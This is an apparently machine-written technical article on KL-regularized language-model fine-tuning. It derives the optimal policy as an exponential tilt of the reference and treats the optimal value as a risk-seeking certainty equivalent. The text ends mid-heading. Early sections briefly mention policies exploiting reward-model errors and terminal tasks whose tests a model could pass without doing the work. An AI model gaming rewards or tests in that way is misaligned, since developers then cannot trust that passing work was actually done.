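# KL-regularized language model fine-tuning as an entropic certainty equivalent under the reference policy

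## The fine-tuning objective and the vocabulary of risk

KL-regularized fine-tuning adapts a language model by rewarding it for good responses and subtracting a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from that of a fixed earlier model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. This optimization problem has an exact solution, and the highest attainable value of reward minus penalty matches a formula from economics for what a gamble is worth to someone who likes risk.

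### Policies, responses and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores on its own actions, whereas in supervised learning it learns from examples to copy. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a policy that takes a prompt x and produces a response y, which a reward function r(x, y) then scores. The notation π(y|x) means the probability that the policy π gives response y to prompt x. The same prompt can lead to a different response on every run, so the model assigns each prompt a distribution over responses.

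The model builds each response out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random, and adds it to the text that it uses as input for the next step. π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this as a Markov decision process, the standard description of step-by-step choice. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token appended, so the only randomness is in drawing the tokens.

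Rewards come from several sources, the classic one being human preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets out the usual statistical treatment, the Bradley–Terry model. Raters see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. The model assumes that each response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring the first is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. A gap of 1 then means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Developers fit a neural network, the reward model, so that its scores reproduce the raters' choices, and can then use it to score any response. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt fits the data equally well, and the scores have no natural zero.

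In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the simplest reward based on such a check, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, as determined by a symbolic checker or unit tests. The comparison runs in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) allow partial credit. A mathematics response earns 0.67 for the right answer and 0.33 for the right format, and a program that fails some of its tests still earns part of the reward.

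Another language model can act as judge. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which reports reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, began with rule-based matching of answers and moved to an AI judge once the problems had answers that could take many valid forms. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and agent tasks, combines all three sources. It reports that rules are precise but cover little, reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit, and AI judges are harder to exploit but noisier. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), adds self-reward, where the score comes from the model's feedback on its own output.

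All of these are proxy rewards. Developers want good answers, and what they optimize is a score that stands in for goodness.

### KL divergence and the penalized objective

For a trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref, the KL divergence on a given prompt is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

This is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become. Suppose that a question admits only two responses, one right and one wrong. The reference policy gives the right one with probability 0.2, and the trained policy gives it with probability 0.5. Then

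KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is also asymmetric, so swapping the two policies in the example gives a different value, 0.193. In fine-tuning, the trained policy is the first argument, so the divergence penalizes it for giving high probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability and the trained policy gives it any positive probability, the divergence is infinite.

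This order also makes the divergence practical to estimate. Developers sample a response from the model in training, compute the log-probability of its tokens under both models, and subtract, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. In token-level code, each token carries its own share of the penalty, while the reward usually comes at the end of the response, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

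The penalized objective for a prompt x is

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

and training maximizes its average over prompts. The symbol E_{y∼π} means the average over responses drawn from π. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference, in units of reward per nat. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt raises J by that constant for all policies alike, so a reward model's arbitrary zero does no harm to the choice of policy.

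In the two-response question, the right response has reward 1 and the wrong one has reward 0. Comparing four policies at two values of β shows what β does.

| Probability of the right response | KL from the reference (nats) | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the reference itself) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.277 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 1.146 | −0.246 | 0.854 |
| 1.0 | 1.609 | −0.609 | 0.936 |

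At β = 1, the KL penalty makes a policy that is always right score worse than the untrained reference, but at β = 0.04 it only slightly reduces the gain from being right. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for training on automatically checked answers and treats 1 as a stress test far above normal practice.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues brought to language models in 2019. Lambert recounts that Ziegler's team adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen target. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered β when it was below, by at most 2% per update. Most recipes that still have a KL penalty now use a small, constant β.

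The KL penalty is usually justified by the limits of the learned reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses of a certain kind, so its scores for very different responses are extrapolations. Zhao makes the same point, and adds that the reference policy carries the fluency and instruction-following of earlier training. On this view, staying near the reference keeps the model where the scores are reliable and its prose is known to be good. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the objective without a penalty makes no reference to the original model, so training can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills that the model already had.

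The other common reason for the penalty is to preserve diversity. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few responses, and a model that no longer samples alternatives stops finding better ones. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on a system that turns questions into database queries, tracked this concentration using entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability widely. In a run with no penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 training steps and stayed low. A second run used β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Its entropy declined more slowly, and its accuracy kept rising well past the point where the first run's had levelled off.

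### The penalty in current training

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use the penalty. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, keeps a penalty toward the initial checkpoint and sets the coefficient separately for each task category. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* uses a coefficient of 0.001. *Ring-Zero* used 0.0001 in its first stage, and in an ablation on a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model, removing the penalty made entropy collapse and the reward crash. Its second stage dropped the penalty, on the grounds that the model by then had a strong starting point and needed room to explore. *Ring-Zero* also replaced the reference policy with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps of the first stage, so a formula for the best policy relative to a fixed reference can apply only between replacements.

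Nominal values of β are hard to compare across training recipes because many methods rescale the reward. They sample a group of responses to each prompt, subtract the group's average reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The division changes the effective KL penalty per nat. For a right-or-wrong reward and a model that succeeds a fifth of the time, the standard deviation is 0.4, so a nominal β of 0.001 acts like 0.0004 on the original reward.

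Many developers have dropped the term altogether, for a mixture of reasons:

- *GLM-5* removes it from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement".
- *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with β = 0 in the second stage of a run. The penalty dragged the model back until its divergence from the reference was close to zero, and the released models all trained without it.
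- *Aryabhata 2* (2026) gives a humbler reason. Two H100 processors did not have enough memory for both the model and its reference.
- *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, sets β to zero. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small penalty had made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

Leaving out the KL penalty can do little harm. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics both ways and found an average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. The result covers one small model and one kind of task, and the scores don't measure skills outside mathematics.

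Lambert explains the trend by arguing that automatically checked rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, which weakens the main argument for the penalty. That comparison seems right, though automatic checkers have flaws too. *Tmax* used an AI judge to inspect its original 14,601 tasks, and the judge flagged 76% as having a test that a model could pass without fully completing the task. *Tmax* repaired most of them before training. Lambert also notes that newer methods for training agents limit how far the model drifts from the slightly different copy that generated its samples, rather than from a fixed reference.

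The KL penalty is one option among several. It remains standard in the theory and in training on learned rewards, but it is often tiny or absent when the reward comes from checking answers. When its coefficient β is zero, the objective is the expected reward.

### Lotteries and attitudes to risk

In decision theory, a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, a ticket that pays $100 with probability 1/5 and nothing otherwise is a lottery. Its expected value, the average payout weighted by probability, is $20. People value such a ticket differently, and economists describe the difference with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each amount of money. Under expected utility theory, a decision-maker ranks lotteries by their average utility. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the decision-maker values as much as the lottery.

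Ann, Ben and Carla value the ticket differently. Ann's utility is the square root of the money. The ticket gives her an average utility of 1/5 × 10 = 2, which is also the utility of $4, so she would swap the ticket for any sure sum above $4. Her certainty equivalent of $4 is below the expected value, so she is risk-averse. Ben's utility is the money itself. His certainty equivalent is $20, the same as the expected value, so he is risk-neutral. Carla's utility is the square of the money, which gives the ticket an average utility of 2,000 and a certainty equivalent of about $44.72. This is above the expected value, so she is risk-seeking and would turn down a sure $40 to keep the ticket.

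A utility curve that flattens as money grows makes the large prize count for less than its face value, and one that steepens makes it count for more. The curve that matters for fine-tuning is an exponential that steepens.

The reference model in the two-response example is a lottery with the same odds as the ticket. It earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/5 and nothing otherwise. The model and the ticket differ in who sets the odds. Ann, Ben and Carla can keep or sell their tickets, but they cannot change the chance of winning. Somebody who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants also faces a random outcome, but can ignore the coin or use a biased one. Risk attitudes in the ordinary sense concern odds like the ticket's, which the decision-maker cannot change.

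Reinforcement learning can include both kinds of chance. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the policy's probabilities govern each action and the environment's probabilities govern the state that follows. When a model answers a question in one go, only its choice of tokens is random, because each next state is the text so far plus the new token. When a model queries a search engine or talks with a customer, the replies it receives are random too. Training can change the probability of any token, subject to a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence from the reference policy, but it cannot change what the search engine returns for a given query.

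The maximum value of the penalized objective has the same form as the value a risk-seeking decision-maker would assign to the reference model's random reward. This raises the question of whether the trained model is risk-seeking.

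## The optimal policy reweights the reference model exponentially in reward

Whether the trained model is risk-seeking depends on what the best policy looks like, and the penalized objective gives that policy an exact formula. It is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This is the exponential tilt of the reference policy, which Lambert calls the "reward-tilted reference". The divisor Z(x), called the partition function, is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy. Each prompt has its own tilt and Z, so we can derive the result for one prompt at a time and omit x from the notation.

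### Deriving the tilt

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The penalized objective J(π) is the average of r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses drawn from π. Substituting the expression for r(y) makes the π_ref terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z + β E_π[log π*(y) − log π(y)]

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, derive the identity by the same substitution. Its first term does not depend on π, so maximizing J means minimizing KL(π‖π*), which compares π with the tilted policy π* rather than with the reference policy used in the penalty.

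The smallest possible value of KL(π‖π*) is zero. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over π gives −KL(π‖π*) ≤ Σ π*(y) − 1 ≤ 0, where the sum covers the responses that π can produce. Equality requires π and π* to agree on every response. So no policy scores above β log Z, and only π* reaches it.

Other derivations use calculus. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on loss of variety in reinforcement learning, adds a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 and sets the derivatives to zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the non-negativity of KL divergence is enough to derive the result without calculus. Z has to be finite, which is guaranteed when the reward has an upper bound. The algebra also works for outputs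 other than text. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies the result to a generator's outputs and to the random noise it turns into them, with the same Z in both cases.

### What follows from the identity

The optimal policy is unique when β is positive but may not be when β = 0, because any policy that produces only the highest-reward responses is then optimal, regardless of how it divides probability among them.

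The identity also implies that a policy's regret, meaning the best attainable value minus the policy's own value, equals β KL(π‖π*). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this for every policy that gives no probability to responses the reference never produces. The regret matters in practice because a neural network may be unable to represent π* exactly. In that case, the best policy training can find is the representable one with the smallest KL(π‖π*).

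A response with probability zero under the reference policy keeps probability zero under the tilt, whatever its reward, because multiplying zero by exp(r/β) leaves zero. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for reaching rare lines of reasoning, describes the result as limited exploration within the reference's support, the set of responses that the reference can produce. A language model seldom gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the usual obstacle in practice is that a response is rare. Suppose a right answer has probability one in a million under the reference policy, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability of about 2%, but training would need a million samples, on average, to find it once.

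Comparing two responses removes Z from the formula:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β].

The odds between two responses under the optimal policy are their odds under the reference, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β. We can therefore compare two responses without computing Z, which is a sum over every possible response, far too many to list. If a reward model overrates a response, that response gets the same boost as one for which the same score is accurate.

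### A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts

Consider a hard problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, with reward 1 for a right response, reward 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1. The exponential factor is exp(10) ≈ 22,026 for right responses and 1 for wrong ones, so

Z = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 22,026 ≈ 221.3.

The optimal policy succeeds with probability 0.01 × 22,026 / 221.3 ≈ 0.9955, or about 99.6%. In terms of odds, the reference has 1 to 99 in favour of success, and multiplying by 22,026 gives about 222 to 1. Every right response becomes about 100 times as likely as before, and every wrong one about 221 times less likely. Within each group the proportions stay the same, so the KL divergence needs only the two totals:

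KL(π*‖π_ref) = 0.9955 log(0.9955/0.01) + 0.0045 log(0.0045/0.99) ≈ 4.580 − 0.024 ≈ 4.56 nats.

The penalty is therefore about 0.456, which leaves a value of about 0.540 out of an average reward of 0.996.

Other policies fall short of the optimal value by the amount that the identity predicts. The untrained reference has a value of 0.01 and a regret of 0.530. A policy that succeeds half the time, with the reference's proportions inside each group, has a value of 0.339 and a regret of 0.201. Raising the success rate to 100% reduces the regret to 0.0004. The optimal success rate is slightly below 100% because removing the last few wrong responses would increase the KL penalty more than the expected reward.

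Changing β moves the optimum between two extremes.

| β | Factor on the odds, exp(1/β) | Success rate of the optimal policy | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.10% | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.67% | 0.0097 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60.0% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 99.99998% | 4.61 |

As β grows, the factor approaches 1 and the optimal policy approaches the reference. As β shrinks toward zero, the policy approaches the reference restricted to its right responses. The divergence approaches log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats, because those responses have a total probability of 0.01 under the reference. Most of the change happens in a narrow range of β. The success rate passes 50% when exp(1/β) = 99, at β ≈ 0.22, and is above 98% at half that value.

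Tan and Hong analyze an idealized training process, natural gradient flow, which moves the whole distribution continuously in the steepest direction under a geometry suited to probabilities. If training starts from the reference, the policy at time t is also a tilt of the reference, with the factor exp(r/β) replaced by exp[r(1 − e^(−βt))/β]. Stopping early therefore gives the optimal policy for a larger β. In the example, training with β = 0.1 and stopping at a 50% success rate gives the optimal policy for β ≈ 0.22. Actual training updates a network's weights from finite samples and may not follow this path.

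### The formula before language models

In statistical physics, the tilt is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. A system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Reward corresponds to negative energy and β to kT, although physicists usually write β for 1/kT. A small β concentrates the policy on the highest rewards, just as a low temperature concentrates a system in its lowest-energy states. In probability theory, the result that this distribution solves an optimization problem is called the Gibbs variational principle.

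Dymetman next follows the formula into control theory, where Kappen and Todorov reached it independently. Kappen used path integrals, and Todorov used a class of decision problems in which the cost of control is a KL divergence. Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning covers the case of a uniform reference. With k equally likely options, the KL divergence from the reference is log k minus the policy's entropy, so penalizing divergence is the same as rewarding entropy, up to a constant. Haarnoja and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2018 with the soft actor-critic algorithm. Dymetman thinks researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results.

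### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The tilt has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the data under it and then rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. Z corresponds to what statisticians call the evidence, the overall probability of the data.

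exp(r/β) can be a probability only if no reward is positive. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the pass/fail example meets this condition and leaves π* unchanged. The likelihood is then 1 for a right response and exp(−10), about 1 in 22,000, for a wrong one. The calculation is the same as for a medical test. If 1% of patients have a disease, and the test detects every case and gives a false alarm for 1 in 22,000 healthy patients, then a patient who tests positive has a 99.6% chance of having the disease.

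On this reading, training is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest member. Dividing the identity by β gives J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π‖π*), so J(π)/β is a lower bound on the log evidence, the same kind of bound that variational inference maximizes.

Korbak and colleagues argue that this explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the optimal policy produces only the highest-reward text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty gives the objective a target distribution that preserves the fluency and variety of the original model. They also argue that reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates, while some methods that match a target distribution work well even though they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that KL-regularized fine-tuning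 succeeds because it matches a target distribution.

The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target from the problem of sampling from it. A developer can pick a bad target, or pick a good one and approximate it badly, and these failures need different fixes. Training is one way to sample from the target, and filtering the reference model's output is another. In the pass/fail example, the filter keeps every right response and keeps each wrong one with probability 1 in 22,000. The kept responses follow π* exactly, but each one takes about 100 draws.

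Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also don't explain why, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, average reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. Tilting partly explains this. If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ√(2 KL), which matches the reported pattern if training passes through policies close to tilts.

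Critics of the Bayesian reading accept the mathematics but dispute what it implies about the goal. One objects that a model should usually give the response that looks best in light of its beliefs, and that randomness has no value in itself. A developer who wants ten different solutions can reward them directly, for example by scoring each attempt on whether it solves the problem given that the earlier ones failed. On this view, the penalty is an aid to optimization that keeps the model exploring and slows the policy's movement enough for developers to update the reward model as responses change. Another critic adds that a well-tuned training algorithm can do without the penalty, because its limits on the size of each update already control the pace.

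Defenders of the KL penalty reply that feedback on difficult tasks may never be good enough to optimize without restraint. A Bayesian who doubts the reward should keep some weight on the prior, and human text already contains a lot about what people know and value. The case for the penalty is even clearer when the model's job is to predict, because fine-tuning can then select one of the conditional distributions the model has learned, and staying close to the original model is part of the aim.

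The identity holds whatever the reason for the penalty, so it cannot settle this dispute. The answer depends on whether the reference model contains information about good responses that the reward lacks. It contains little such information for a mathematics problem with a reliable checker, and many recipes now drop the penalty on such tasks, which fits the critics' view. There is a stronger case for treating the reference model as part of the goal when the reward comes from a model fitted to a limited set of comparisons.

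### When the optimum itself lacks diversity

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving variety, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the claim formal. It argues that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the optimal policy, which therefore cannot collapse onto a few responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the reverse in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They contend that under the usual settings the correct solution is itself mode-collapsed, meaning that it concentrates on one kind of response when several kinds are good. Better optimization would therefore not help, on their account.

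Both results are correct, because a probability can be positive and still too small to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with rewards that differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, they calculate that the optimal policy makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so no one would ever sample the worse one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives a matching bound for whole strategies for solving a problem. If the best strategy has probability s under the reference and its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least Δ, its probability under the optimal policy is at least s/[s + (1 − s) exp(−Δ/β)]. For example, a strategy with 10% probability under the reference and a reward advantage of only 0.05 gets at least 94% at β = 0.01.

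A different problem arises when two responses have equal rewards, because their odds then stay exactly as they were under the reference for every value of β. Suppose that in the pass/fail example the 1% of successes consists of a textbook solution at 0.9% and an unusual one at 0.1%. The optimal policy gives them 89.6% and 10.0%. The unusual solution is now about 100 times as likely as before, but the textbook solution is still nine times as likely. Lowering β removes the remaining wrong responses without changing that ratio.

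When one response has a higher reward and another has a higher reference probability, β determines which is more likely under the optimal policy. The two are equally likely when their reward gap equals β times the gap in their reference log-probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues test this in a small simulation where one response has reward 0.75 and reference log-probability −4.05, and a rarer one has reward 1 and reference log-probability −5.95. These two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. As expected, the solution favours the common response at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

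They also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with reward 1 for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The formula accounts for the preference for 1 but not for the runs that settled on 2, since the optimum keeps the original odds between the two answers. Those runs must have collapsed because of the training process, where chance early successes can reinforce themselves.

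*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, so that rare successes count for more. An older remedy is to add an entropy bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus with coefficient η changes the optimum to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) exp[r/(β+η)], up to rescaling. With η equal to β, the nine-to-one ratio between the two solutions falls to three to one. But this also flattens the reference's distribution over bad responses and halves the effect of reward on log-odds.

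A more targeted method relies on the fact that a suitable reward can make almost any distribution optimal. Setting r(y) = β log[p(y)/π_ref(y)] makes p the optimal policy, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a reward of this kind to recover a chosen target exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues apply the principle only to good responses. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, picks the good response most likely under the reference model and raises the reward of each less likely good response by β times the difference in log-probability. In the example, the unusual solution would receive a reward of 1 + 0.1 × log 9 ≈ 1.22, and the two solutions would each get just under half of the probability.

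In many runs of the integer experiment with this change, the model learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often while keeping the correct format. The evidence from open-ended writing is weaker. On creative prompts, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 for the original model, 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard training methods, and 4.14 with the modified reward. With standard errors of about 0.24, these differences are too small to establish that standard training reduced diversity or that the modified reward restored it. Scores from a second reward model, not used in training, improved from about 1.3 to 1.45.

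## The optimal value is a certainty equivalent of the reference model's reward

In the pass/fail example, the reference model solves the problem 1% of the time, and the best policy at β = 0.1 has a value of 0.540. In general, the optimal value is V* = β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. V* is also the guaranteed reward that a certain kind of gambler would value as much as the reference model's random reward.

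### Exponential utility

Suppose that a gambler, Dora, has the utility function u(r) = exp(r/β). Her curve steepens as r grows, and every additional β of reward multiplies her utility by e, about 2.72. Her certainty equivalent for a random reward is the sure amount c whose utility equals the lottery's average utility:

exp(c/β) = E[exp(r/β)]

c = β log E[exp(r/β)].

If the lottery is the reward of a response drawn from the reference policy, the expectation on the right is Z, so the entropic certainty equivalent is c = β log Z = V*. In the pass/fail example, Dora's average utility is 221.3, which is also her utility for a sure 0.540, so she would turn down a sure 0.5 to keep a 1% chance of winning 1.

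Under exponential utility, raising every outcome by the same amount raises the certainty equivalent by that amount. Most other risk-seeking utilities lack this property. Carla, whose utility is the square of the money, valued a one-in-five chance of $100 at $44.72, which is $24.72 above its expected value. If the ticket also came with a guaranteed $100, she would value it at $126.49, only $6.49 above the expected value. Dora's utility is exponential, so her premium over the expected value would not change. Likewise, adding a constant to every reward raises the optimal value of the penalized objective by that constant.

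Dora values a gamble far above its expected value only when the prize is large compared with β. At β = 0.1, she values a 1% chance of winning 1 at 0.54, which is 54 times its expected value. If the prize is 0.01 instead, she values the same chance at 0.000105, about 5% above its expected value of 0.0001.

### Which sign is risk-seeking

Most of the literature on risk is about caution, and its standard formula is Dora's with the sign of the risk parameter reversed. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) uses the utility function (1 − exp(−bx))/b, where b stands for the paper's risk parameter. The certainty equivalent is then −(1/b) log E[exp(−bX)]. This is at most the mean when b is positive, which makes the agent risk-averse, and at least the mean when b is negative. It approaches the mean as b approaches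 zero.

V* is the certainty equivalent −(1/b) log E[exp(−br)] with b = −1/β. Setting b = 1/β instead gives −β log E[exp(−r/β)], the risk-averse version common in finance. Under this version, at β = 0.1, a 1% chance of a reward of 1 is worth about 0.001, a tenth of its expected value.

Bahrami and colleagues note that researchers disagree on the sign of the parameter. Work on control adds to the confusion because it usually minimizes costs. In *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) use the same formula, −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λf)], but call positive λ risk-seeking. Both labels are correct, because f is a cost here and a certainty equivalent below the mean is therefore a favourable assessment. Replacing f with −r and λ with 1/β turns the formula into −V*. In any notation, a certainty equivalent above the mean indicates risk-seeking if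 larger outcomes are better.

Bhole and colleagues also write each risk attitude as an optimization over alternative distributions q. For rewards, the risk-seeking value is a best case:

max over q of E_q[r] − β KL(q‖π_ref).

This is the fine-tuning problem. The risk-averse value is a worst case:

min over q of E_q[r] + β KL(q‖π_ref).

Both solutions tilt the reference, toward high rewards in the best case and toward low rewards in the worst. In the pass/fail example, the probability of success is 99.6% in the best case and about one in two million in the worst.

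The entropic formula has other uses in fine-tuning. *CurveRL* (2026) discusses it as an explicit training objective, with a parameter for how strongly training favours high-reward responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies it to the uncertain score of a single response. V*, by contrast, is the maximum of the ordinary penalized objective, which depends on the reward only through its average.

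### Variance, rare successes and the two limits

V* is never below the reference model's mean reward, because Dora's utility curve is convex. For large β, a power series shows where the excess comes from:

V* = mean + variance/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) + κ₄/(24β³) + …

The coefficients are the cumulants of the reward under the reference policy, which describe the shape of the reward's distribution. The third, κ₃, is the average cubed deviation from the mean, and it is positive when the distribution has a long upper tail. A risk-seeking agent therefore values spread, and it values rare high rewards more than their effect on the variance alone would imply. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, print the variance term with a minus sign. It should be a plus sign in their notation too, because they intend a negative parameter to penalize variance.

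The series approximates V* well only when β is large compared with the spread of rewards. For the pass/fail example at β = 1, the first three terms add up to 0.0166, close to the exact value of 0.0170. At β = 0.1, the first five terms add up to 1.32, more than the highest possible reward. The series diverges for this example once β falls below about 0.18, so "mean plus a bonus for variance" describes V* poorly at the small values of β that developers use.

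Spread in the reference model's rewards raises V* because training can make higher-reward responses more likely. Suppose that every response from one reference model receives partial credit of 0.5, while responses from another receive 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.5. At β = 0.1, V* is 0.500 for the first model, because no change in probabilities could raise its reward, and 0.931 for the second.

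V* approaches the mean reward under the reference policy as β grows, and the highest reward that policy can produce as β shrinks toward zero. For pass/fail rewards with success rate p, V* is close to 1 − β log(1/p) when β is small. The table shows both risk attitudes for p = 0.01, where the mean reward is also 0.01.

| β | Risk-averse certainty equivalent | Risk-seeking certainty equivalent (V*) |
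|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0095 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0063 | 0.0170 |
| 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0.181 |
| 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.540 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.770 |

The two agents value the lottery almost equally at β = 10, but at β = 0.05 one values it over 1,500 times as highly as the other.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

V* is one of four numbers that could be taken as a measure of how well a model does on a prompt. Here are all four for the pass/fail example and for rewards that are normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

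| | Pass/fail, β = 0.1 | Normally distributed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward under the reference policy | 0.01 | μ |
| Optimal value, V* | 0.540 | μ + σ²/(2β) |
| Mean reward under the optimal policy | 0.996 | μ + σ²/β |
| Highest possible reward | 1 | no upper limit |

The four numbers are in the same order for every reward. V* is at least the reference mean because keeping the reference policy gives that mean with no KL penalty. It is at most the mean reward under the optimal policy because it equals that mean minus a KL penalty. If all responses have the same reward, the four numbers are equal.

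After ideal training, the model in the example solves the problem 99.6% of the time, but V* is 0.54 because the objective subtracts a KL penalty of 0.456. Test scores don't include this penalty, so V* is not a forecast of performance.

In the normal case, the series for V* stops after the variance term, and the penalty equals half the gain in mean reward. With β = σ, the mean reward rises by one standard deviation, and V* exceeds the reference mean by half a standard deviation. With β = σ/10, the mean would rise by ten standard deviations. The reference model would produce a response that good about once in 10²³ draws, so none would appear in a training run. Actual rewards are also unlikely to stay normally distributed that far from the mean.

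Developers can estimate V* before training by averaging exp(r/β) over a sample of the reference model's responses, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with eight responses per prompt in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*. The estimate is biased because the logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms, but they show that the bias shrinks quickly with more samples if the success rate is not too close to zero.

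Eight samples are too few to estimate V* reliably when the success rate is 1%. They contain no success 92% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. With one success, the estimate at β = 0.1 is 0.792. The true value is 0.540. Brantley and colleagues smooth their estimates by using β = 1/2 to estimate V* and β = 0.001 for the training that follows. The two settings imply very different attitudes to risk. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, V* is 0.031 at β = 1/2 and 0.995 at β = 0.001.

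### A ticket and a menu

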